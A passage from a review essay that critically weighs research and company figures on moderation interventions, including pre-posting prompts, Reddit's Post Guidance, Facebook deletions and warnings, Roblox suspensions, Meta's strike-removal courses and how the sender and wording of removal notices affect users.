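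The researchers recommend changing the prompt's wording and design from time to time. This makes sense if users click through out of habit, but the study tested only one version, so it could not show whether a new one would restore the original response. If users click through because they have learned that the prompt has no consequences, new wording would help only until they noticed that the new prompt has no consequences either.

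### Prompts that name a community's own rule

Twitter's prompt asked people to review their post without telling them which words were the problem. Reddit has tested a more specific kind of prompt. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a feature that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is still typing. Volunteer moderators write the checks, choosing a pattern of text to require or forbid, a message to show, and whether to block the post until the user fixes it.

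For example, the question-and-answer community r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark. Under Post Guidance, a user who types a title without one sees the rule and cannot submit the post until they add it. Without Post Guidance, the user can submit the post, but AutoModerator, Reddit's tool for removing posts automatically, may then remove it. Many of the rules concern format or topic, so the experiment is mainly about people who break rules by accident rather than people who want to insult somebody.

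The trial covered 97,616 desktop users in 33 communities. Users joined the trial when they first opened the form for a new post in one of these communities between 24 July and 28 August 2023. Reddit randomly assigned half of them to see the guidance, and the researchers followed everyone for 28 days.

The guidance discouraged some posts and saved others. The two groups were almost the same size, so the raw totals are comparable:

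| Posts | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Still up afterwards | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Moderators and software had been removing more than half of what users submitted. With guidance, the share removed fell from 56.5% to 47.3%, and the number of posts that survived rose by 5.8% per user, although the true increase could be anywhere from 0.6% to 11.2%. (The paper gives the cut-off for survival as 72 hours in one place and 24 in another.)

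The guided group had about 8,200 fewer removed posts but only about 1,300 more surviving ones, so most of the reduction in removals reflects posts that users never submitted. Some of those users may have realised that their post did not belong there, while others may have had something worthwhile to say and given up. The totals do not separate these two groups.

AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer contributions from guided users, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often, but removals by human moderators did not fall. Guided users' posts also attracted 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher quality. They acknowledge that part of that gain would probably disappear if everybody had the feature, because guided and unguided posts were competing for the same readers' attention.

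The researchers had hoped that people whose posts succeeded would become more involved in the community, but guided users overall did not. They were active on 1.4% fewer days, voted on 1.9% fewer and contributed on 2.0% fewer, though all three differences could be due to chance. This suggests that guidance did not drive users away, at least over four weeks. But these results and the 5.7% fall in posts started give little support to the idea that early guidance makes people keener to take part.

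Among users who submitted at least one post, guided users contributed on 29.5% more days than the control group. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the feature encourages those who succeed and discourages those who do not. They warned that this comparison could be biased but could think of no particular factor that would bias it. Persistence is an obvious candidate. The guidance put an obstacle in front of some users, and those who got past it were probably keener on the community to begin with than the control group, who faced no such obstacle.

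The same difficulty affects the evidence of evasion. Among users who submitted something, human moderators removed 17.7% more from the guided group. The researchers suspect that some people used the message to identify the forbidden word and then respelled it, so their posts got past AutoModerator and a person had to deal with them. That is plausible, since a message that names the forbidden pattern helps spammers as well as honest users. But a user could also delete the flagged word in good faith and still have an off-topic post. For example, somebody asking for technical help in a community that bans such questions might remove the word "support" and think that this was all the rule required.

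Post Guidance had about the same effects on people who had not visited the community in the previous 90 days as on those who had. Newcomers should benefit most if the feature works by supplying information, but regular readers may not know the posting rules either, especially if they have never posted. The feature improved survival more in communities that had written more than seven rules and in those that had previously relied heavily on AutoModerator. These differences were not random, though, since moderators chose how many rules to write. The communities had also volunteered or accepted an invitation, and Reddit employees helped some of them improve their rules, so an average community might benefit less.

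### Telling everyone the rules in advance

Posting the rules where everybody can read them should provoke less reactance than a prompt, because a prompt singles somebody out after a classifier or pattern match has flagged a problem. The communication researcher J. Nathan Matias tested this approach on r/science, a large Reddit community for discussing research, and published the results in 2019.

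Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* describes an experiment on 2,190 discussions between 25 August and 23 September 2016. A notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The notice raised a first-time commenter's chance of following the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%.

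According to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, discussions with the notice were also 70% more likely to attract new commenters. One explanation for why people joined in rather than withdrew is that they expected less abuse where the rules were visible. But if the number of newcomers' comments rose by anything like 70%, moderators would have had more rule-breaking comments to deal with, even though a smaller share of them broke the rules.

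The notice combined elements that are separate in the previous section's accounts: information, a suggestion that respectful discussion was normal there, and a mention of both removals and 1,200 moderators. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

In a similar test on Nextdoor, Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, showed community guidelines to randomly chosen members as they joined discussion groups. According to Grüning and Katsaros, this reduced the number of comments that other members reported. Both successes involved people joining a community, when they may be unsure how to behave.

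General appeals for civility seem to do less. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) recruited 4,081 people to use a simulated social media feed and showed some of them one of seven messages before they entered it. Each message appealed to what other people do, what other people approve of, the user's own standards, empathy or reputation, or asked the user to calm down or think carefully. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content, but the message about what other people do increased engagement with relatively harmless content.

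Timing might explain the contrast with Twitter, since a general message arrives long before anyone is about to type an insult, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Celadin and colleagues measured reactions to other people's content in a simulated feed, whereas Katsaros and colleagues counted what users of a real platform wrote.

### What companies report about their own prompts

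Most published figures on prompts come from the companies that run them, without a description of the experiment, the size of a control group or the text of typical edits. Nextdoor has released more than most. *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods* (2019), which introduced Nextdoor's Kindness Reminder, gives the results of early American tests. The reminder appears when a member is about to post a comment that might hurt a neighbour. It links to the guidelines and lets the member edit or withdraw the comment. Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024) describes the AI-generated rewrites that the company added to the reminder in 2023. TikTok's figure comes from TechCentral.ie, which attributes it to the company.

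| Prompt | Company figure | Published design? |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness Reminder, early tests | 1 in 5 people pressed "edit" (Nextdoor) | No |
| Kindness Reminder, 2021, 2022 and 2023 | 35%, 36% and 36% edited or withheld the content; the 2023 figure includes the AI version (Nextdoor) | No |
| AI rewrites, 2023 | 26% of those who saw a rewrite used it (Nextdoor) | No |
| Both versions of the reminder, 2023 | 15% less rule-breaking content (Nextdoor) | No |
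| TikTok's comment prompt | Nearly 4 in 10 withdrew and edited their comment (TechCentral.ie) | No |

In the Twitter experiment, 31% of prompts led to an edit or a cancellation, which is close to what Nextdoor reports. But only 17% led to a cancellation or milder wording, and offensive replies fell by just 6.4%. Publishing only the 31% would be accurate but would make the prompts look much more effective than they were. Nextdoor's figure may be less misleading, because people there use their real names and may edit more sincerely, but nobody outside the company can check without a sample of the edits.

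Nextdoor's 15% drop may be more informative, since it measures rule-breaking content rather than the number of people who pressed a button. However, the report does not specify what comparison produced the figure. If Nextdoor randomly withheld the reminder from some members, 15% would be a large effect, more than twice Twitter's. If it compared the same members before and after a prompt, much of the drop could be due to people calming down.

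The AI rewrites let users accept a suggested version without working out what was wrong with their own, which may make a civil reply easier but teach them less. Nextdoor counted complaints from only 0.16% of the people who saw the AI version. Some said the rewrite changed their meaning or did not sound like them. The low complaint rate is weak evidence that the others were happy with it, because most people who dislike a suggestion just ignore it.

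Instagram's prompts have changed in ways that matter for the theory, although the company's announcements concentrate on design. Instagram's *Our Commitment to Lead the Fight Against Online Bullying* announced an AI-driven notice to people whose comments might cause offence. CBS News' *Instagram to hide negative comments on posts* describes a later version, a pop-up warning that began "This may go against", which referred to rules as well as feelings. In 2022, Meta added a prompt for people about to reply to somebody else's offensive comment (Meta, 2022). This prompt is based on the assumption that the user is the injured party, and is meant to prevent retaliation. Meta also began reminding people to be respectful when they sent a first private message to a creator. A randomised test of these versions could help separate the effect of being accused from the effect of pausing.

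Nextdoor members argue about fireworks every summer, so the company shows a short reminder to anyone writing a post on the subject that might start a fight. Nextdoor's *Our Fireworks Reminder Ran at Twice the Scale This Year* (2026) reports that the reminder appeared 37,283 times between 18 June and 7 July 2026, and that 19.5% of the people who saw it edited their post, compared with 19.2% in 2025. The company concluded that a well-timed prompt keeps working as it scales. The edit rate did hold steady as views doubled, but this does not show whether the effect fades when the same person sees a prompt repeatedly. A reminder that runs for three weeks a year may largely avoid that problem, because few people will see it often enough to stop noticing it.

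Nextdoor (2026) also credited its AI-powered Kindness Reminders with helping members during 2025, but this time gave no rate of edits. YouTube's help page on comments describes reminders before posting too. Tara Wadhwa, TikTok's American policy director, described its prompt in a launch announcement, and Instagram's and Meta's accounts are also launch announcements. These announcements, like the Twitter study, show what the companies introduced in earlier years, but not what their users see in 2026.

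## Notices and penalties after a post is removed

A removal notice reaches a user after the post has gone, so it can only affect what the user writes next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues carried out the largest study of what people do after an automated removal. It covers 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta.

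### Comparing users on either side of a threshold

People whose comments Facebook deletes differ in many ways from people whose comments it leaves up, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared users whose comments had nearly the same score. If the threshold for deletion were 0.8, comments scoring 0.799 and 0.801 would be about equally menacing, and which side of the threshold each fell on would be close to chance. If the users' later behaviour differs sharply at the threshold, deletion is the likely cause. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

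Facebook's threshold is not a perfectly clean line. Facebook deletes some comments that score below it, for instance after users report them, and other systems spare some comments that score above it. Crossing the threshold therefore raises the chance of deletion sharply, but not from 0 to 100%. The "fuzzy" version of the method corrects for this with a division:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

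Suppose, using invented numbers, that authors just above the threshold have 0.07 fewer violations over the next week than authors just below it, and that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 0.6. Of every 100 authors who cross the threshold, 60 lose a comment because of it, and those 60 must account for the whole reduction of seven violations. The effect of a deletion is therefore 0.07 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.117 fewer violations.

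The division is valid only if nothing else changes at the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used comments within five percentage points of the threshold, gave the closest ones the most weight, and ran several checks. Scores did not bunch just under the threshold, as they might if people were rewording threats to stay below it. Commenters' earlier behaviour showed no jump at the threshold either. But the method measures the effect of deletion only for borderline comments, and people who post blatant threats might react differently.

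### What users did after a deletion

The researchers counted a later violation whenever Facebook hid or deleted another of the user's comments. They analysed first offenders, who had no recent violation and received only a warning, separately from repeat offenders, who had one recent violation and also could not post for 24 hours. The table shows how much the deletion reduced these counts.

| Days counted | First offenders: fewer violations | First offenders: fewer comments | Repeat offenders: fewer violations |
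|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 5.7 | 0.16 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 4.0* | 0.17* |
| 28 | 0.19 | 2.0* | 0.28 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

First offenders just below the threshold averaged about 0.23 violations in the first week, so a deletion roughly halved the number. Much of that fall may have occurred because the warned users wrote about a third fewer comments, which would by itself account for about two-thirds of it. As noted earlier, though, the fall in violations outlasted the fall in commenting.

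Each row of the table counts everything since the deletion, so the last row covers all four weeks, not just the fourth. If deletions had kept preventing violations at the first week's rate, the four-week figure would be about 0.47. It was 0.19, which suggests that around 60% of the benefit came in the first week. The users who got no warning may also have committed fewer violations as time passed, leaving fewer to prevent.

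Either way, the early gain did not reverse. Users who resented the deletion had four weeks to retaliate with more threats, but on average they did not, or at least not with threats that Facebook detected. The count came from Facebook's own enforcement, so users who disguised their threats well enough to avoid detection would appear to have behaved well.

The results for repeat offenders are less certain because the seven-day analysis included only about 30,000 of them, compared with about 162,000 first offenders. Still, repeat offenders seem to have responded about as much as first offenders. The researchers left the day of suspension out of the count, so the fall was not just a result of locking people out. Repeat offenders also commented less in every period, but chance could explain all of those decreases.

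### Why the warning cannot be separated from the deletion

Facebook deleted a comment, warned its author and put a mark on the author's record at the same score, so the study cannot show how users would have behaved if Facebook had deleted their comments without telling them.

Facebook hides comments at a lower threshold than it deletes them, and it doesn't warn the people who wrote the hidden ones. Comparing hiding with deletion therefore seems to offer a way to isolate the effect of the warning. Hiding had no detectable effect on later violations. Among 723,278 first offenders, the estimate for the first week was a rise of 0.007, and the data rule out a fall of much more than 0.01. Deletion with a warning reduced later violations substantially, so the warning might explain the difference.

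However, comments near the hiding threshold had lower scores than those near the other threshold, so the people who wrote them may have had less to correct. Hidden comments also stay visible to anyone who chooses to see all comments, so users can keep arguing beneath them.

There is also evidence that deletion has an effect separate from the warning's. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that in threads with no more than 20 comments at the time, a deletion led to about 0.9 fewer violations by *other* participants, who received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had been removed. They found no clear effect in longer threads. Presumably, the deleted comment would have provoked other participants to break the rules in their replies. Its author might also behave better because there are no angry replies to answer.

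To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the deletion, Facebook could delete every comment above the threshold and randomly choose which commenters to warn immediately. No harmful comment would have to stay up, but leaving people unaware of a removal would raise other problems, including legal ones in the European Union.

The comparison may also understate the effect of deletion. Facebook had usually already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study mostly compares deleting a comment with hiding it, not with leaving it visible.

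### Using the delay before human moderators act

Researchers can also study removals by using the time human moderators take to reach a post. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) did this in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, which studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. Each removal is a public warning, usually with a reason and instructions for appealing, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban.

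About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some users kept posting in the meantime. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the last comment a user wrote before learning of the removal with the first one afterwards. People may calm down over a few hours anyway, so the researchers matched each user with another whose rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer, and subtracted the change in the second user's comments over the same period from the change in the first's.

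Users broke the rules less often in their first comment after a removal, while matched users showed no similar fall. This happened both in the thread where moderators had removed the comment (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). Deleting a comment in one discussion cannot end a quarrel in another, so these users were probably responding to the news of the removal, which helps with the question the Facebook study leaves open. The reason for the removal, the public embarrassment or the prospect of a ban could explain that response.

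The researchers also ran a simpler before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals where the user had written at least ten comments both before and after. After a removal, these users swore less, won more votes, persuaded more people and commented more often. The comparison with matched users could not test how often people commented, and it confirmed none of the other improvements. The before-and-after analysis was misleading partly because users had been breaking rules more and more often leading up to the removal, so some improvement was likely whatever the moderators did.

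But the matched comparison covers only one comment before the removal and one after, so it could have missed a modest or gradual change in swearing. It also covers only people who kept posting. Users whose comments had been removed left ChangeMyView at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after the researchers accounted for users' earlier activity. Nobody knows whether those who left were disruptive or valuable members.

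Similarly, a more recent University of Florida analysis of Reddit found that users tended to break rules less often after moderators removed one of their posts (described in Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*).

ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) describes an experiment in which a researcher reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter and left others alone. He found no evidence that reporting changed how toxic or active the posters were, but the people attacked in the reported tweets spent 13 more minutes a week on the platform. The lack of change among posters is weak evidence against an effect of removal, because reporting a tweet raised its chance of being removed by only 1.4 percentage points. Even if each additional removal had prevented one hateful tweet, the average would have fallen by only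 0.014 tweets per reported poster.

### What a longer suspension adds

Roblox has tested the penalty separately from the notice. In *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025) describe two randomised experiments on suspension length, with a total of 774,049 users. All three researchers worked for Roblox at the time. The experiments ran from 19 July to 14 August 2024 and covered users aged 13 or over whose offence another user had reported. Roblox excluded the most serious offences.

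In the first experiment, users got a one-hour or one-day suspension after their first violation in a month. In the second, users got a one-day or three-day suspension after their second violation in a month. All users had to acknowledge a notice before they could play again, so any difference between the groups should come from the length of the suspension.

Neither experiment had a group without a suspension. But each suspension began when moderators issued it, even if the user was offline, so some people in the one-hour group came back to find that theirs had already ended, which made it little more than a warning.

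Over the whole first experiment, 27.0% of users suspended for an hour broke a rule again, compared with 25.2% of those suspended for a day, a relative fall of 6.7%. Other users filed 4.6% fewer reports against those suspended for a day. In the second experiment, a three-day suspension reduced reoffending from 47.2% to 43.4%, a relative fall of 8.1%, but any change in reports could have been due to chance. The next table shows the share of users who had reoffended by a given day, counting from the start of the suspension.

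| Reoffended within | 1 hour (first experiment) | 1 day (first experiment) | 1 day (second experiment) | 3 days (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| 14 days | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| 21 days | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

Gleason and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a longer suspension fades but lasts for at least three weeks. But their results are running totals, so a gap that opened in the first week would still be visible in the third even if the two groups had behaved identically after the first week.

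The longer suspensions apparently prevented or postponed offences in the first week and made little difference afterwards. Among users who got through the first week without reoffending, about 23% of each group in the first experiment had reoffended by day 21, as had about 40% of each group in the second. These figures are approximate because the later rows cover only the users who joined early enough to be followed that long.

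Some of the first-week effect occurs because suspended users are locked out and cannot misbehave. However, many users seem to have evaded their suspensions. After the shorter suspension ended and while the longer one was still running, the longer one reduced reoffending by 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. A suspension that nobody could evade would have reduced it by 100%. The researchers think suspended users switched to other accounts, which Roblox's software can often link to the same person.

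The relative effect was largest for people with the cleanest records:

| Earlier violations | Reoffended after 1 hour | Reoffended after 1 day | Relative fall | Fewer reoffenders per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 16 |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 19 |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 18 |

The longer suspension stopped about as many people per thousand from reoffending in each group (last column), which suggests that it was not most effective for first-time violators, although Gleason and colleagues describe it that way. First-timers seldom reoffend anyway, so preventing even a few cases is a large relative change.

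The longer suspensions did not drive many people away. First-time violators suspended for a day instead of an hour played 1.5 fewer hours, out of about 29 over the experiment. That is roughly what they would normally play in a day, so the suspension could account for the whole loss. The playing time of people with five or more earlier violations did not measurably change in either experiment. If the harsher penalty provoked anyone to behave worse, others must have improved enough to outweigh it.

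### Notices in voice and text chat

Roblox cannot block an insult in voice chat before other players hear it, so it notifies the speaker afterwards. Roblox says its classifier assesses speech within 15 seconds, after which the speaker sees an on-screen notice that identifies the policy they broke and offers an appeal. If the speaker continues, the penalties escalate and can end in the loss of voice chat. Nothing is deleted, which avoids one problem with the Facebook study, but users may still be responding to the threat of a penalty.

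According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), abuse reports in the United States fell by more than 50% per hour of speech after the company introduced the classifier and notices. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, without a control group. Reports would also fall if calmer people took up voice chat, or if users stopped reporting abuse because they expected the software to deal with it.

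Roblox's tests in text chat produced much smaller changes. The company reports that notices and time-outs during play led to 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties from abuse reports. It describes these as experimental results but has published no details of the design. Time-outs also reduce filtered messages automatically, because users cannot trigger the filter while they are blocked from typing.

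A difference this large between voice and text may be real, since Roblox's text filter was already blocking offensive messages before anyone saw them, while abusive speakers may have had no immediate feedback. But we would also expect this difference if much of the 50% fall had causes other than the notices.

### Teaching users the rule they broke

Another approach is to teach people the rules after they break them. Tyler, whose research on why people obey the law appears earlier, tested this on Facebook with Katsaros and other colleagues in two studies published in 2021. *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale Law School's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), summarises both. Katsaros co-wrote the guide and spent seven years at Facebook.

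The first study surveyed people whose posts Facebook had removed. Those who felt fairly treated were less likely to break the rules again, even after the researchers accounted for their past violations. The second was a randomised test in which some users received a lesson about the platform's rules in the week after a removal. According to the guide, the lesson led to a small but statistically significant improvement in rule-following. These users also submitted fewer appeals.

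Because everyone in the second study had already lost a post, the test isolates the effect of the extra lesson better than any comparison between people with and without a removal. But the lesson was also another contact from Facebook, so it could have worked by reminding people that the company was watching. Appeals could have fallen because more people accepted correct decisions or because more people gave up on contesting mistakes.

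Teaching people the rules can only help those who misunderstand them. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules. Ten per cent did not know that Twitter had rules. Nearly a third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, 18.5% because they were defending themselves or somebody else, and about 10% because they had lost their temper. Only 1.6% admitted wanting to harm someone.

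People tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, and those who answer a survey may be more cooperative than those who ignore it. Still, the answers suggest that a lesson about the rules could be relevant to a large minority of users. It would probably do less for people who knew the rule but lost their temper. They might benefit more from a prompt before posting.

### Meta's move from blocks to lessons

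Meta used to be quick to impose long blocks on Facebook users, including 30-day bans on posting. In 2023, it announced that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after repeated warnings and explanations (Bickert, *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*). It kept immediate penalties for serious violations, such as posts involving terrorism or child exploitation. The 24-hour suspensions in the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore come from an older, stricter system.

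Bickert, then Meta's vice-president of content policy, supported the change with an internal finding that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, but the finding cannot show that without a control group. In the Facebook deletion study, first offenders just below the threshold, whose comments had not triggered the automatic deletion and warning, averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so at least 77% of them had none. A week is much shorter than 60 days, but the comparison shows that a large majority can avoid breaking the rules again without being corrected.

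Since 2024, Meta has also let people erase a first strike. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) says that after a first violation, most users see a notice that lets them appeal or remove the warning. To remove it, they take a short course on the policy they broke, and Meta then deletes the strike and any restrictions that came with it. The removed post stays down. Users can erase a strike this way once in 12 months, but not for the most severe violations.

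In theory, an optional course that lets users undo part of the damage should provoke less reactance than an ordinary penalty, because users can choose whether to take it. It also weakens the threat of punishment, so it should work poorly if users follow the rules out of fear.

Many people do not take up the offer. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) gives figures for 12 January to 10 April 2025:

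| | Opened the notice | Started the course | Finished it | Finished, as a share of those who opened the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 7.1 million | 2.6 million | 2.1 million | About 30% |
| Instagram | 730,000 | 340,000 | 290,000 | About 40% |

Meta emphasises that more than 80% of the people who start the course finish it, but most of the people who drop out do so earlier, after opening the notice and before starting the course. Some of them presumably appealed instead.

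Meta also asked users who started the course what had happened. On Facebook, nearly half of those who answered chose "I didn't know the rule", and more than 35% chose "You misunderstood my post". Meta treats the first answer as evidence that many violations are unintentional. That may be right, but people trying to clear their record have an obvious reason to choose an innocent explanation. Automated moderators make mistakes, so the second answer will sometimes be true, and those users had to study a rule they had not broken.

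According to Meta's 2024 announcement, people who erased their first strike by taking a course became less likely to break the same policy again. This is weak evidence that the course works, because people who choose to take it probably care more about the rules, or about their accounts, than those who ignore it. To test its effect, Meta could offer the course to a random half of first offenders and compare everyone who was offered it, including those who did not finish, with everyone who was not.

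People who earn money on Facebook have a second incentive to follow the rules after taking the course. Meta's *Helping Creators Avoid Unintentional Mistakes* explains that if a creator breaks a rule again within a year of erasing a warning, the new warning is permanent. Further violations can reduce the account's reach and its opportunities to make money. Creators who behave well after the course may therefore have learned the rule, or they may only be protecting their income.

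## How the sender, the wording and mistakes affect the response

A message about a removed post may come from a bot or a named moderator, and it may give a reason, a link to the rules or neither. The Facebook and Roblox studies did not vary the sender or the content in these ways. These features vary more on Reddit, because volunteers run each community and choose their own methods.

### Bots, named moderators and team accounts

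Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of sender on Reddit, using messages from January 2021 to December 2025. They counted an account as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto", as a shared team account if it contained "modteam", and otherwise as a named human moderator. Bots sent about 10.2 million of the 11.8 million messages.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after a team account's, and 0.045 higher than after a named moderator's. Withdrawal, which the researchers call self-censorship, was 0.085 lower after a bot's message than after a team account's, and 0.072 lower than after a named moderator's.

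What these numbers mean depends on how the researchers scored each user. For withdrawal, they compared the number of posts in a fixed period after the removal with the number before it:

withdrawal score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))), where x = ln(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. The score reaches 0.5 when a user's posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. The resistance score depends on further moderation actions as a share of later posts and actions combined. It reaches 0.5 only when that share is half. Compliance is what remains after both scores. The table applies the formulas to four invented users who each had nine posts before the removed one.

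| Later posts | Further moderation actions | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |

(The paper prints the slope of the resistance formula as both −0.2 and −20. These figures use −20, which reproduces the median score it reports.)

A user who draws four more moderation actions therefore scores higher than one who behaves perfectly but posts half as often. People moderated by bots and by team accounts had almost the same average resistance scores, so nearly all of the 0.078 gap must come from withdrawal. Bots did better mainly because the people they moderated kept posting, and there is little sign that those people broke fewer rules. Keeping users has some value to a community, but most readers would expect "compliance" to mean more than continued posting.

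### Were the bots talking to different people?

About 55% of the bots' messages were about accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma (the score Reddit users earn from other people's votes), compared with 15% of named moderators' messages and 18% of team accounts' messages. Someone with a new account may have written nothing wrong, and the usual way to earn karma is to post more somewhere else.

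Withdrawal is also hard to measure among new users. If the removed post was a user's first, a single later post is enough to give them a withdrawal score of about 0.065, the same as someone whose posting hasn't changed. If they never post again, the published formula gives no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The clearest cases of withdrawal could be missing, depending on how the researchers handled these users. The way the score is calculated could therefore explain part of the bots' advantage.

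Zhou and colleagues reply that the gap persists within each type of violation, though it is modest for formatting mistakes and much larger for harmful or illegal content. Handling more account problems therefore cannot be the only reason bots look better, but the comparison does not account for differences within a category. Bots usually act on something definite, such as a missing tag, while people take the cases that need judgement and are easier to dispute. The category for harmful or illegal content includes both copyright infringement and sexting, and bots and people may have handled different mixtures of cases. Bots also worked in 51,738 communities and named moderators in only 7,964, so differences between communities may explain part of the gap.

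The researchers acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish causes, but they suggest that bots have an "impersonality advantage" because their messages look like routine enforcement, and so feel less like a personal judgement and provoke less reactance. This is plausible, but slightly more withdrawal followed messages from a shared team account than from a named moderator, even though a team account is less personal. Zhou and colleagues explain this separately, suggesting that users cannot tell who is behind a team account and so feel that an appeal is hopeless. Moderators could easily test the idea by sending identical notices from a bot or a named account at random.

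The study also has limited relevance to abuse. Its list of removal reasons does not include insults, although some insults may come under "prohibited" or "harmful" content.

### Length, reasons and tone

Zhou and colleagues also examined the wording of the messages. They used software to count different kinds of words and punctuation, then statistically combined the counts into 32 styles, such as "message length and elaboration". They then tested whether each style's link with users' behaviour depended on the violation. Of 480 tests, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

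The table gives three styles' coefficients for resistance. A positive number means that messages with more of the style went with more resistance.

| Style | Account problems | Formatting | Harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more elaborate messages | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Numbers combined with words about people | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| Clauses joined by words such as "and" or "because" | 0.34 | −0.22 | −0.08 |

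Long messages were associated with more resistance in all cases, especially after serious violations. The association was almost as strong (0.80) after removals for low-quality or unsourced posts, so seriousness doesn't fully explain it. Connected reasoning was associated with less resistance to formatting rules, where the user can usually fix the problem and post again, but with more resistance to account requirements, perhaps because an explanation doesn't help a user whose account is too new.

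Responses varied with the kind of friendly wording. Messages that combined exclamation marks with helpful language were associated with less resistance, particularly for harmful content. Messages that addressed the user directly and positively were associated with less withdrawal but more resistance. Zhou and colleagues recommend short, helpful messages for serious violations and reasoned guidance for procedural ones.

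However, moderators choose their words, and they may write more when a case is contentious or the user already has a bad record. Many messages are templates, so an apparent effect of wording may reflect differences between the communities that use them. Nearly everyone's resistance score was close to zero, so these results describe a small minority of users.

The coefficients are a poor guide to wording a message. The r/science notice in Matias's experiment mentioned 1,200 moderators, and numbers like this were associated with more resistance on Reddit generally. Yet the notice improved rule-following in a randomised test. That may be because it appeared before anyone had a comment removed, but the randomised result is more reliable evidence of what such a notice does.

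### Do explanations improve later posts?

In an earlier study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were told why a post was removed had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is consistent with the small differences in resistance that Zhou and colleagues found. The Reddit evidence suggests that the sender has little effect on whether people break the rules again.

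Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert also found that the explanations often taught users about a community's norms, which fits the account of corrections as information. But users who got explanations went on to post less, so part of the fall in removals could have come from there being fewer posts to remove. Communities that explain removals may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

The University of Florida analysis of about 10,000 Reddit users, which was also observational, had a similar result. Alsup reports that users' behaviour improved more after a removal when they received an explanation or guidelines.

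Explanations look better for participation in surveys of users than in posting records. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had a post removed. Only 18% accepted the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it happened and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation or read the guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

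People who intend to return may not do so, which could reconcile the survey with the fall in posting. People who already like a community may also be more willing to read its guidelines and forgive its moderators. Neither study randomly assigned explanations, so the effect of explanations on participation is uncertain.

### What other readers learn

Reddit moderators often explain a removal publicly, at the top of the discussion, where many people other than the rule-breaker may read it. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) looked for an effect on these readers in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They treated anyone who commented in a discussion with a removal explanation in June 2022 as having seen it. They matched about 4,800 such users in each community with others who had similar histories but had not commented in one of these discussions.

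The bystanders posted more over the following months than the matched users, and comments made up a larger share of their activity. The researchers suggest that a visible explanation shows that somebody is looking after the community, but much of the difference more likely comes from how the two groups were selected. Bystanders had to have commented in June, whereas matched users only had to have posted at some time in the preceding months. Some of the matched users may have left before June, which would make the bystanders look more active even if none of them had read the explanation.

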